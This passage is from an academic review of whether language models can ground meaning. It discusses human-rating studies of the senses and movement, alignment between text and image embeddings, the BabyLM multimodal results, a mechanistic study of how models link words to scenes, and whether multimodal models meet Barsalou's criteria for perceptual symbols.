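In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.90 for pleasantness, but at only 0.38 for movements of the foot or leg and 0.27 for vision. Xu and colleagues suggest that models do worst on movement either because people seldom describe it or because knowing about it depends more on having a body. The scores of the models trained on images don't show which explanation is right, because those models also differed from the text-only ones in other ways.

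A low score may also mean that a model handles the rating scale badly. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini. The model can take in images, but its ratings for vision correlated with people's at only −0.08. Further training on human ratings of other English words raised its overall agreement with people on the senses and movement from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet agreement about movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

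The gains in another language and for movement suggest that the model already had some of the relevant knowledge and that training on human ratings made it easier to express. But those ratings contain perceptual information, so the final score doesn't measure what the model had learned before this training. Training on questions and answers instead helped much less.

Newer and larger models match human sensory ratings more closely. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) asked four GPT models how strongly 3,611 words evoke each of six senses. GPT-4 and GPT-4o agreed closely with people, though the models tended to link words to too many senses and to rely on loose associations between words. GPT-4o can process images, sound and video, but it did no better than GPT-4.

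*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, May 2026) had 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, among them colour, touch, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.89. Larger models generally did better.

The same models did far worse when prompted to list whatever came to mind for an abstract word. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into sensory and motor experiences, feelings and other internal states, social content and word associations. They then checked whether models and people gave each kind of answer for the same words. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models were not reliably better. The models gave too many word associations and too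 few internal states, which Barsalou considers essential to abstract concepts. So a model may correctly identify a word as involving emotion when asked, but seldom mention the emotion otherwise.

These newer results don't isolate the effect of text, because leading models now also train on images. A cleaner approach is to compare what separately trained text and vision models learned.

### Matching text embeddings with image embeddings

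The embeddings of two separate models can't be compared number by number, because the first entry in one list has nothing to do with the first entry in the other. Researchers can instead look for a linear map, which turns and stretches one space to fit the other. *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (2024) sets out the standard method. Given pairs of image embeddings *z* and caption embeddings *h*, it chooses the table of numbers *W* that makes this total as small as possible:

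Σ |*W*ᵀ*z* − *h*|²

The test of a linear map between a vision model and a language model is whether it also works for new images. According to *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), a 2022 study found that one such map connected the two models well enough for the pair to caption images and answer questions about them, without further training of either model. A linear map is too simple to learn what a dog looks like, so most of the structure must already have been in the two models.

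In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models trained on different kinds of data converge on the same representation of the world as they grow more capable. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's theory that the things people perceive are shadows of ideal forms. Their measure compares neighbours. Take a photograph and find the *k* photographs most similar to it according to the vision model. Then take its caption and find the *k* most similar captions according to the language model. The score is

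*s* = (number of items on both lists) / *k*

averaged over all the photographs. If three of a photograph's ten neighbours are also its caption's neighbours, it scores 0.3.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, showed that this score depends strongly on the size of the collection. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, a vision model and a language model scored 0.135, compared with about 0.010 by chance. When the researchers searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008, which is still thousands of times the chance level but means that the models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred.

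In a small collection, the nearest match to a car may be the only other car, so both models match the two. In a large one, the vision model can match it to a car photographed from the same angle and the language model to a caption about the same make of car, which are both reasonable but different matches. Agreement between pairs of vision models did not fall in the same way. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, agreement between text and images stayed stable. Text and vision models therefore seem to agree about broad categories, but much less about which items within a category are most alike.

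They also found that the newest language models no longer aligned better with vision than slightly older ones. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced this partly to poor captions. Across 21 language models, scores on a general knowledge test correlated with alignment at 0.46 when the captions came from Wikipedia, and at 0.66 when people had written detailed descriptions. Cutting the descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so their quality mattered more than their length.

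With good captions, the best pairings of a text model with a vision model scored just above 0.3, higher than CLIP's own text and image encoders. Two models of the same kind scored about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pairs at a time, so their higher scores don't show that text and images agree in fine detail.

Other papers from autumn 2026 seem to disagree about whether the two spaces match. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) find in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map aligns existing text and image representations. They trace the mismatch to the data and expect it to persist however large models become. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. Both findings can be right if the match is close enough to be useful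 but never exact.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if their data depict the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of it. Ordinary text and photographs don't fully meet this condition because each contains much that the other leaves out. The paper also reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned with vision better than language models 660 times larger. It concludes that predicting the next token is an inefficient way to achieve this alignment.

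### Matching without any pairs

A linear map between the text and image spaces is learned from images paired with their captions. If the two spaces are similar enough, these pairs may be unnecessary. Suppose a text model gives "cat" and "dog" a similarity of 0.8, "dog" and "truck" 0.3, and "cat" and "truck" 0.2. A vision model has three unlabeled groups of pictures, A, B and C. It gives B and C a similarity of 0.7, A and B 0.3, and A and C 0.2. The best match between the two sets of similarities makes A the trucks, B the dogs and C the cats.

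This works because the three similarities differ. On an evenly spaced colour wheel, many matchings would fit equally well. *It's a (Blind) Match!* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) applied the idea to real models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026), a review of such studies, reports that the method matched up to 100% of the classes correctly in a set of ten. A classifier built this way put 51.1% of pictures in the right one of ten classes, compared with 10% for guessing.

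Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted sets of categories. A later paper, *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), goes further by generating pictures from captions. It connected a text encoder trained on web pages to an image generator that had never received text. Without any matched text-image pairs, the system scored 0.419 on a measure of how well the pictures fitted their captions. An ordinary linear map trained on ten pairs scored 0.389, but one trained on 100 pairs did better than the new method.

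This is a serious challenge to Harnad's dictionary argument. The dictionary of *zibs*, *daxes* and *wugs* had so few entries that they fitted rocks as well as rivers. A large body of text contains many more relations, which can rule out most of the wrong matches. If someone who had learned Chinese only from books could later see, they might work out what many of the words referred to without anyone pointing things out. But they would still need to see, and it is a separate question whether matching words to things would give the words meaning.

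### Borrowed knowledge

The usual reply is that text contains perceptual structure only because the people who wrote it could see, hear and move. This correctly identifies the source of the knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model lacks it. People blind from birth also learn about colours from others, and Harnad regards such borrowing as the main advantage of language. His objection to text-only models has to be that they have no grounded symbols with which to understand what they borrow. In *Language writ large* (2025), he still holds that they lack grounding, and suggests that regularities in human language at a very large scale may explain why they seem to understand so much.

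The reply has more force against the Platonic hypothesis. People write captions and also choose what to photograph, where to stand and what to leave out of the frame. Text and images may therefore resemble each other because both reflect human interests. Ramidi and Scharp argue on similar grounds that a shared structure need not reflect anything fundamental about reality. It could also come from the methods that produce embeddings, the way human brains process information or conditions on Earth.

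A text-only model depends on what writers report about the perceptible world, which also limits what it can learn. If writers rarely mention how a movement feels, the model has little to learn from. The low scores for movement in Xu and colleagues' study fit this explanation. And if writers repeat a mistake about how something looks, the model can check it only against other texts.

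## What images and sound add to a language model

Images and sound could clearly teach a text-only model things about the world that writers leave out, but whether they would improve its language is less clear. Testing this requires comparing two models on text-only tests, where the models differ only in whether their training included images.

### Word learning with and without images

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, trained small language models from scratch on web captions. The training sets ranged from 4,300 captions (about 64,000 words) to 2.1 million captions (about 32 million words). Some models only learned to predict the next word. Others also received the photographs, through a DINO image encoder. The tests checked whether words that people consider related had similar embeddings, and whether the embeddings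 contained facts such as that elephants are large. A sentence test checked whether the model gave "Wear your shoes" a higher probability than "Eat your shoes".

Images helped most when the researchers trained the model on single words instead of sentences. They split each caption into words and trained a contrastive model to match each word with the photograph. With little data, this model did better than the text-only one at judging which words are related and at predicting their features. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and with the largest set the text-only model did as well or better. The single-word model was also worse at telling synonyms from opposites. It could hardly tell nouns from verbs, which is unsurprising because its training data contained no sentences.

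That comparison changes the training task as well as adding images. A design called GIT allows a cleaner comparison because it places the image's embedding before the caption and then predicts the next word exactly as a text-only model does. GIT improved only slightly on the text-only model and judged pairs of words almost identically. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the two sources of information compete, and that a model with both learns words mostly from the neighbouring words and makes little use of the picture. None of the designs did better than text alone on the sentence test.

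Images can also improve word embeddings in other set-ups. *Language with Vision* (2022) added visual information to embeddings made by GloVe, a method based on word counts, and reported better scores on word-similarity tests, even when GloVe had learned from small collections of text. But these gains, like those Zhuang's group found, are in judging similarity between single words, which is a small part of language.

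### Keeping the gain as text grows

The same three researchers then looked for a way to stop the competition. Their method, in *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2024), adds two losses together:

L = L(next word) + 0.3 × L(image match)

The first part is ordinary next-word prediction. The second is a contrastive loss that makes the embedding of each word in a caption similar to the embedding of the photograph. This loss applies only to the network's first layer, where a word's embedding can draw on at most the two tokens before it. The photograph therefore influences the embeddings of individual words, and the later layers can still learn how words combine.

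With this change, the benefit for word relatedness and features lasted up to the largest training set, of 50 million tokens. The researchers also trained models on a mixture of captions and ordinary text, and measured their perplexity on new text without pictures. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. The new method lowered perplexity by about 5%.

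This is good evidence that images can improve a model's language, since the test included no pictures. The improvement is small, though, and at least part of it came from better predictions of concrete words. The model's judgements about verbs were much the same as the text-only model's. Fifty million tokens is a realistic amount of language for a young child, but commercial models train on thousands of times more text, and nobody has shown that the gain would persist at that scale.

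### The BabyLM contests

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly contest to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the amount a child hears. In 2024 the organisers added a collection of images with text and a track for multimodal models. They supplied two baseline models, GIT and Flamingo. Flamingo connects a language model to image features through extra attention layers. No entry beat either baseline, so the organisers reused both in 2025.

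*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports only one entry in the multimodal track, BitMar. The table compares it with the track's baselines and with two text-only baselines that were also trained on 100 million words. The human-likeness score measures, among other things, whether a model assigns low probability to the words that slow people's reading. The score can be negative because it includes correlations.

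| 2025 model | Images in training | Language tasks | Human-likeness | Visual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT (mixed) | No | 62.7 | 24.2 | |
| GPT-2 | No | 55.4 | 17.1 | |
| Flamingo | Yes | 55.8 | 4.1 | 49.3 |
| GIT | Yes | 54.7 | 7.6 | 49.7 |
| BitMar | Yes | 49.0 | −9.3 | 26.7 |

Flamingo and GIT were about as good as plain GPT-2 on the language tasks and well behind GPT-BERT, which won the text-only contest the year before. The scores suggest that captioned photographs are a poor replacement for half of a child-sized body of text, but they don't measure what the photographs contributed. Half the words in the multimodal training set are captions, which take the place of conversations, stories and subtitles, and GPT-BERT's advantage comes partly from its design.

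Some participants found improvements. In a prize-winning workshop paper, Ganescu and colleagues beat the baselines with a gate that adjusts, for each token, how much the model relies on the image. They also argued that the image embeddings supplied by the organisers limited the models' performance. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) addressed multimodal models' weakness on grammar tests by merging them with text-only models.

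In 2026 the organisers dropped the separate track because it had attracted too few entries and none had outperformed the baselines (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Entrants may still train on photographs, but the captions count towards the word limit. All the tests use only language, so images help an entrant only if they improve the model's language.

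### Different effects on speech and text

*The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots, 2025) found that images did more for a text model than for a speech model. The opposite might be expected, because speech models learn plenty about sound and much less about meaning. The study compared wav2vec2, a speech model trained without text or images, with FaST-VGS+, which starts from wav2vec2 and also learns to match spoken captions with photographs. It also compared BERT, a text model that learns by predicting missing words, with a version of BERT trained further on captioned photographs.

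The first test used single words cut from audiobook recordings by 80 speakers. After visual training, two recordings of the same word had much more similar embeddings than before. The embeddings of synonyms did not move closer together, and in the later layers they moved slightly apart. So visual training helped the speech model recognise a word across voices, but not group it with words of similar meaning.

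In a second test, the researchers sorted 117 words into nine groups, including vegetables, vehicles and emotions. They looked for the directions in each model's embeddings that best separated the groups, then scored the separation. A score of 1 means tight, distinct groups, and 0 means that they overlap. These are the scores from one layer of each model:

| Model | Concrete words | Abstract words |
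|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| BERT with visual training | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| wav2vec2 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| FaST-VGS+ (visual training) | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Visual training made the groups of words more distinct in the text model but less distinct in the speech model. With 117 words and embeddings of 768 numbers, a search for the best directions can separate the groups somewhat by chance, so wav2vec2's high scores may overstate how well it separates them. The synonym result doesn't depend on such a search, and it supports the same conclusion.

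The result for synonyms seems to conflict with a finding by Alishahi and colleagues, who studied a network whose final embeddings no longer distinguished synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch". The results may differ because that network was trained only to match captions with pictures, whereas FaST-VGS+ also kept training on sound. Many words in audiobooks are also unlikely to appear in captions. Sauter and colleagues suggest that current methods of visual training strengthen groups of related words only where a model already represents meaning prominently. They tested only one pair of models of each kind, so the difference between the kinds could also come from how these particular models were trained.

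### How a language model links a word to a scene

All of these studies measure a model from the outside, but Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, traced the link between words and scenes inside the network. They used transcripts of conversations with children that also note what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, an *environmental* token for its use in descriptions of the scene and a *linguistic* token for its use in speech. To the network, the two tokens for "book" are as different as "book" and "giraffe", so it has to learn from the transcripts that they go together.

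The test uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word. After a scene in which a child asks for a new book, the model has to complete the spoken sentence "I love this …". The researchers then swap the book in the scene for something else, such as a toy, and measure how much more surprising the spoken word "book" becomes:

gain = surprisal(wrong scene) − surprisal(right scene)

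If the model gives "book" a probability of 0.10 after the right scene and 0.02 after the wrong one, the surprisals are 2.30 and 3.91, and the gain is the difference, 1.61. Wu and colleagues averaged the gain over 100 nouns, with ten scenes for each.

The gain grew steadily during training in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer type. Early on, it was largest for words whose two tokens had often occurred close together in the training data. Later this relationship weakened while the gain kept growing, so counting co-occurrences can't fully explain what the networks learned.

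The LSTM, an older type of network, showed almost no gain. Wu and colleagues point to its inability to look up an earlier item by its content. The LSTM also compresses everything so far into a fixed-length list of numbers, but that alone can't be the reason, because Mamba-2 keeps a summary of fixed size too.

A transformer does this with attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In a 12-layer transformer, the researchers found heads that collected information about the scene into the environmental token, which they called *gather* heads. In the middle layers, after the gather heads, they found *aggregate* heads, which carried information from the environmental token to the position just before the spoken word.

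Finding such heads doesn't prove that the model relies on them, so Wu and colleagues switched them off and compared the effect with switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. They repeated the experiment on dialogues about photographs, with embeddings of image patches in place of the environmental tokens:

| Heads switched off | Surprisal, scene in words | Surprisal, photograph |
|---|---|---|
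| None | 4.77 | 7.69 |
| Aggregate heads | 5.62 | 8.96 |
| Random heads, same number | 4.76 | 8.11 |
| Gather heads | 4.69 | not tested |

Switching off the aggregate heads made the model assign the right word a considerably lower probability, while switching off the gather heads did no harm. There is therefore strong causal evidence for the aggregate heads but no causal evidence for the gather heads, at least in these simple scenes. In LLaVA-1.5, a full-sized multimodal model, the researchers found many heads with the same pattern but did not switch them off.

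Calling this symbol grounding is debatable. In the first experiment, the "scene" consists of words that a transcriber wrote, so the network links symbols with other symbols, much as Harnad's dictionary does. Wu and colleagues accept that this experiment could be described as a study of how models bind symbols together. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with photographs, because the image encoder had learned from images alone. That experiment shows how a model uses a picture it is given to predict a word, but it doesn't show that training with pictures makes the model better at language when there are none.

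### How current models take in images and sound

Most multimodal language models combine an encoder for images or sound, a language model, and a small network that connects them. LLaVA-1.5, a typical open model released in 2023, divides a photograph into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, and a CLIP image encoder produces an embedding for each one. A two-layer network converts these 576 embeddings into the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives them along with the user's question and predicts its answer one token at a time. Models can process audio in the same way, using embeddings of short stretches of sound. Some systems instead approximate the sound with discrete codes, which lets the model generate speech by predicting further codes.

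LLaVA-1.5 learned nearly all of its language from text. Its language model is a version of Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens. It then learned to use images from about 1.2 million examples. Even if each contained 1,000 tokens of text, they would add less than a thousandth to that total. Its image encoder had also learned from captions. Companies seldom publish such figures for their leading models, some of which train on text and images together from the start. But a multimodal model's ability to write well is not evidence that it learned to write from images.

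In *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025) doubt that connecting the senses to language in this way leads to human-like understanding. Their main objection is that these models learn from enormous datasets in random order, while children build complex concepts on simple ones. Results from the BabyLM competition give this objection little support. Putting training data in a helpful order was again the most popular strategy in 2025, but Charpentier and colleagues report that changes to the network or its training task worked better. However, the contestants mostly reordered text, while Farkaš and colleagues have in mind a robot that learns by acting.

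### Learning language from sound alone

Experiments with models trained without text show how much these systems depend on it. In 2024 Santiago Cuervo and Ricard Marxer trained speech-only language models of different sizes and measured how their grammar and understanding of short stories improved with computing power. They estimated that linguistic skill grows up to three orders of magnitude more slowly than in text models. An improvement that requires ten times more computing in a text model could require thousands of times more in a speech model.

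Much of the extra computing probably goes into predicting voices and background noise, which text leaves out. In 2025 Gallil Maimon and colleagues found that models improve much faster when they start from a text-trained language model and then learn from mixtures of speech and text. This is a practical way to build a voice assistant, but it avoids the problem of learning language from sound.

### When text and perception disagree

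A model that has learned most of its language from text may keep relying on text when it also has images or sound. Xie and Alanwar review a test in which the words of a recording contradict the voice, such as a young adult saying "I am an elderly adult". When asked about the voice, twelve audio models gave the answer that matched the words 64% of the time and the correct answer, which matched the sound, only 6% to 31% of the time, depending on the model. This is partly because their speech encoders had learned to transcribe, for which pitch and age are mostly irrelevant. But some of this information reached the language model, which failed to use it.

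Xie and Alanwar then measured how six models combine an image with a sentence. The picture showed a blurred marker on a ruler, and the sentence gave a range for its position. When two sources disagree, the best estimate gives more weight to the more precise one. If their typical errors are σ₁ for the image and σ₂ for the sentence, and both follow a bell curve, the image should get this weight:

*w* = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

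With errors of 0.1 for the image and 0.2 for the sentence, the image's weight, *w*, is 0.8. If the image puts the marker at 0.40 and the sentence puts it at 0.50, the best answer is 0.42. All six models gave the image more weight when it was relatively more reliable, but the weight changed only 11% to 82% as much as it should have under the researchers' preferred calculation, which treats the sentence as a range. Between 39% and 78% of the answers repeated the midpoint of the stated range. The average answer may therefore look like a compromise when it is a mixture of answers copied from the sentence and answers read from the image.

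The models relied on the picture more often in a test with objects in the wrong colour, such as a purple banana. They named the colour shown for 64% to 79% of clear images. Using the word "banana" in the question instead of "object" lowered this by four to nine percentage points, which shows that what the models had learned about bananas had a modest effect on their answers.

Robot-control models can have the opposite bias and ignore language. OpenVLA-OFT followed a changed instruction 97% of the time when the same scene allowed ten different tasks, but at most 1% of the time when the arrangement of objects had always revealed the task in training. For π0.5, the figures were 97% and 28%. This suggests that a model learns to use a source of information when that source adds something the others don't. It would also explain why GIT gained so little from photographs, if the surrounding words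 already supplied most of what it needed to predict a caption.

This explanation is incomplete, because it also matters which source a model learns to use first. In most multimodal language models, that source is text. Xie and Alanwar trained OpenVLA on images with a coloured square that identified the task, expecting the model to start ignoring instructions. It never learned to use the square, apparently because it could already follow the instructions.

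Drawing partly on research on people, Xie and Alanwar argue that a model should use language for input and output but not for its internal representations. People with severe aphasia can lose most of their language and still do arithmetic and reason about other people's thoughts. Image encoders trained without language now match CLIP when connected to a model that answers questions, and models that reason in embeddings beat those that reason in words on several tasks. However, nobody can check reasoning in embeddings by reading it.

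The case is weaker for current language models than for brains. When researchers disabled the units that respond most to language in these models, performance fell on every task posed in words. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild takes the models' success as a sign of how much thinking can be done in language. Xie and Alanwar's experiments don't settle this, because they measure which inputs a model relies on, not the form of its internal representations.

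## Whether learned image and sound representations are perceptual symbols

A model that links the word "horse" to pictures of horses has learned from perception, but it may not store what it has learned in the form Barsalou's theory requires. Harnad would accept names in a separate code as long as they connect to the senses. In Barsalou's stricter theory, the stored fragments of perception stay in the system that perceives. Words call up these fragments, which record only some aspects of what was perceived, come from several senses, and combine into new simulations.

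### Stored in the perceiving system

Barsalou classed ordinary digital computers as amodal because they turn a press of the full-stop key into a string such as 1011 and then work only on the string. He thought a computer could have perceptual symbols if it picked out part of the state of an input device, stored it with related memories, and later recreated a combination of those memories in the device. Such a machine would represent an absent horse by partly restoring its camera system to the state a horse had once caused.

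In a feedforward neural network, signals run one way, from input units through hidden units to the output. Barsalou compared the input units to a simple perceptual system and the hidden units to a conceptual one. He called the hidden units arbitrary, and so amodal, because training starts from small random connection strengths, and two networks that start differently will represent the same picture with different hidden patterns. He made an exception for networks that use the same units in perception and thought. In a reply to Liane Gabora, he added that blending many experiences into one general pattern doesn't make the pattern amodal unless a separate set of units recodes the experiences.

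A two-encoder model such as CLIP fails this test because only its text encoder runs when it receives a caption. The resulting embedding resembles that of a matching picture, but the caption doesn't reactivate any part of the image encoder. The model would therefore fail even if one counted the image encoder's last layer as perceptual. One could do so because Barsalou's broad view of perception includes neurons that respond to a line whatever its length or angle.

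Multimodal language models come closer to having perceptual symbols. In LLaVA-1.5, embeddings of image patches pass through the same layers as words, so some units may respond both to a photograph of a horse and to the word. But much of the recognition of the horse happens in a separate image encoder, which is not used when the input is only text.

Models that generate images can come even closer if they also take images as input, because a model that never receives images has no perceptual state to recreate. Meta's Chameleon represents images and words as tokens in a shared vocabulary and processes both with one network. Given a description, it can produce the same kind of token that it would receive from an image.

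### Which side a shared embedding falls on

Barsalou's argument from random starting strengths conflates arbitrariness in the individual numbers with arbitrariness in the similarities between representations. Suppose one network represents a horse as (0.8, 0.6) and a cow as (0.6, 0.8), and a second network, trained from a different start, represents them as (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The individual numbers differ, but the cosine between horse and cow is 0.96 in both. The similarities match less closely across real networks, but they depend on the data and the training task as well as on the random start.

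Barsalou also calls symbols arbitrary when the similarities between them need not match the similarities between the things perceived. For example, he says the amodal symbols for blue and green need be no more alike than those for blue and red. A trained image encoder usually gives similar pictures similar embeddings, so an embedding shared by pictures and captions isn't arbitrary in this sense. But it is amodal by his main test, because the model can compute it from a caption without using the units that process pictures. It therefore doesn't clearly fit either of his categories, perceptual symbols or arbitrary amodal ones.

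### Aydede's objection

The philosopher Murat Aydede argued, in a commentary printed with Barsalou's article, that Barsalou had never adequately defined "perceptual". Aydede considered three possible definitions.

On one definition, a symbol is perceptual if it belongs to the same system as the perception that produced it. This definition is circular unless we can independently identify which systems are perceptual. A symbol also doesn't count as perceptual just because perception caused it, since perception helps cause almost every symbol that amodal theories propose.

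Perceptual symbols could also be defined by their resemblance to what they stand for, but a pattern of firing neurons doesn't look like a horse. If "resemble" only means that horses reliably cause the pattern, many theorists whom Barsalou opposes would also count as believing in perceptual symbols. The last option is to define them by their location in the brain's sensory and motor areas, but Aydede replied that amodal symbols might be there too.

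Barsalou answered that scientists had identified the brain's perceptual systems without relying on any theory of concepts, and that he was using their results. He admitted that the brain systems behind introspection were mostly unknown. His reply deals with the charge of circularity, but it doesn't rule out an amodal code inside the visual cortex.

The reply also helps much less with machines, because there is no independent account of where their perception ends. Engineers call one part of LLaVA-1.5 the image encoder and another the language model, but these names mainly reflect how the parts were first trained. The language model's layers also process the image. The model partly meets Barsalou's first criterion if those layers count as perceptual, but not if only the image encoder does.

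### The remaining criteria

The other criteria depend less on where perception ends:

| Criterion | Two-encoder model | Multimodal language model | Model that reads and generates images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schematic | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Several senses | Usually sight, sometimes also hearing | Sight, hearing or both | Usually sight |
| New simulations | No | Descriptions only | Yes |
| Called up by words | Words find a match | Not shown by its answers | Yes, on request |

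Schematic symbols leave out detail. In Barsalou's example, a person stores a ball's shape without its colour or texture, so they can add blue or yellow later. Contrastive training also discards detail, such as the speaker's voice, but it keeps whatever helps to tell one picture from another. It need not store shape separately from colour.

Barsalou's list of senses includes the feeling of one's own movements, emotions, and mental operations such as comparing two things. Models trained on images and sound lack all of these. Barsalou thought a machine could have perceptual symbols without human senses, but would need those senses to have human concepts. By that standard, a machine that learned through a camera and a microphone would have different concepts from ours, however well it learned.

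The two-encoder model falls furthest short at producing new simulations. It can score how well a picture matches a caption but can't produce either. Barsalou discussed a similar limitation in latent semantic analysis, a method that derives the meanings of words from which words occur together. He accepted that the method would come close to his own theory if it tracked which parts of perception occur together. He thought it would still fail, because a simulation also needs an arrangement in space and time, and because associations alone don't yield new combinations. An image generator does better at both arranging and combining. It can draw a pitted lavender chair, Barsalou's example of something a person can imagine without having seen it.

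Drawing a chair from a description isn't enough to show that an image generator has perceptual symbols. In Barsalou's theory, a person understands words by having the simulation they call up. A generator usually processes the description first and then produces the picture as its output. The picture plays no part in interpreting the words unless something then uses it to answer a question or draw a conclusion.

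### Attempts to build the theory

The most ambitious mathematical proposal is Perlovsky and Ilin's (2010) *Grounded Symbols in the Brain Computational Foundations for Perceptual Symbol System*. It starts from the problem of recognising a scene, for which a system must match sensory signals to stored models of objects. Trying every combination is infeasible, since by their count 100 elements allow 100¹⁰⁰ combinations.

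Perlovsky and Ilin's solution, dynamic logic, avoids the search by starting with vague models, so that at first almost any signal fits every model a little. The process then adjusts each model towards the signals that fit it best, makes it slightly more exact, and repeats the comparison, so the matches gradually become clearer. They identify these models with Barsalou's simulators, because the models send signals down towards the senses as well as receiving signals from them.

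This gives the theory a definite mechanism for matching a simulation to what someone perceives, which Barsalou had left open. But in the main example, the system learns to recognise situations from objects it has already identified, which skips the step from raw sensation to objects. The case against other methods is also weak. Perlovsky and Ilin say that Gödel proved formal logic inconsistent, but he proved that consistent systems capable of basic arithmetic are incomplete. They also expected neural networks to need impossibly many training examples, but the networks described earlier did not need that many.

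They cite earlier implementations by Angelo Cangelosi and colleagues, including the networks that learned "symmetric" from the names of shapes. Those networks grounded new words in words they had already learned, but they fit Harnad's theory better than Barsalou's because they had hidden units between the image and the name, an arrangement that Barsalou singled out as amodal.

Other researchers have written programs that interpret language by running a simulation. *Neurosymbolic AI for Situated Language Understanding* (2020) describes a system that Nikhil Krishnaswamy developed in 2017 for verbs of motion. A phrase like "roll the ball" doesn't give a speed or direction, so the system fills in missing details with random values and generates visual simulations of the result. This is much closer to re-enactment than comparing two embeddings is. However, the simulations take place in a virtual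 world that people designed, so they aren't built from the system's own past perceptions.

Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, trained one network both to name actions and to predict how they change a scene. Each example has a picture taken before the action, a short description, and a picture taken after it. In some examples the network receives both pictures and predicts the words. In others it receives the first picture and the words and predicts the embeddings of the second picture patch by patch, or works backwards from the second picture to the first. The visual part had already learned from images, but the language part started from scratch.

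The table shows how well the network predicted verbs in combinations of verb and object that were absent from training, such as a familiar verb with a new but familiar object. It gives surprisal in bits, so lower is better:

| Examples that predict words | Examples that predict a picture from words | Verb surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 8.53 |
| 50% | 50% | 8.05 |
| 33% | 67% | 8.61 |

An even mixture raised the typical probability of the right verb by about 40%, though only from 0.27% to 0.38%. The benefit disappeared when the model had too little practice predicting words. With a different loss for training the picture predictions, the same even mixture made almost no difference to surprisal (8.59 against 8.57), but a mixture that only worked backwards lowered it to 7.89.

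Simulation helped the network learn verbs more than nouns. Among verbs, it helped most with those that name a result, such as "open" and "slice", and less with those that name a manner of moving. This makes sense, because a pair of still pictures shows what changed but little of how it changed. This is also the first result described here in which predicting a perceptual state from words improved the learning of those words. The network meets several of Barsalou's criteria unusually well, because it processes pictures and words together and predicts pictures in the same format in which it receives them. But the word test always supplied both pictures, so it doesn't show that the network simulates anything when it receives only words.

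### Giving models the tests designed for people

Jones and Trott (2024), in *Multimodal Language Models Show Evidence of Embodied Simulation*, adapted the experiments in which people read a sentence and then see a picture. Because models can't be timed as people are, they compared how strongly a model associates the sentence with each of two pictures. For instance, a model should associate "The egg was in the skillet" more strongly with a fried egg than with one in its shell. The models were sensitive to implied shape, but the results for colour and orientation were mixed.

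A longer study that year by Jones, Benjamin Bergen and Trott found that the models were sensitive to shape and colour but not to orientation, size or loudness. The models' preferences didn't fully account for people's responses to the same materials. For shape, a model that processes the sentence and picture together predicted human responses better than CLIP did, although CLIP had trained on far more data.

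These results are weak evidence that models simulate. CLIP encodes a sentence without running its image encoder, so if it scores the fried egg higher, the difference must come from what training has already built into the text encoder, not from re-enacting the sight of a fried egg. This adds to the doubt about whether people's faster responses to matching pictures show re-enactment.

As with people, better evidence comes from interfering with the system. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, did this to ten versions of multimodal models while they answered questions that contained no pictures. They averaged a model's representations of text and of images, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, *v*, with a length of 1. They then removed that direction from the list of numbers *h*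 that represents each token inside the network:

new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

If *h* is (2, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then *h* · *v* is 2, and subtracting 2*v* from *h* gives (0.8, −0.6). This removes the part of *h* along *v* and leaves the part at right angles to *v* unchanged.

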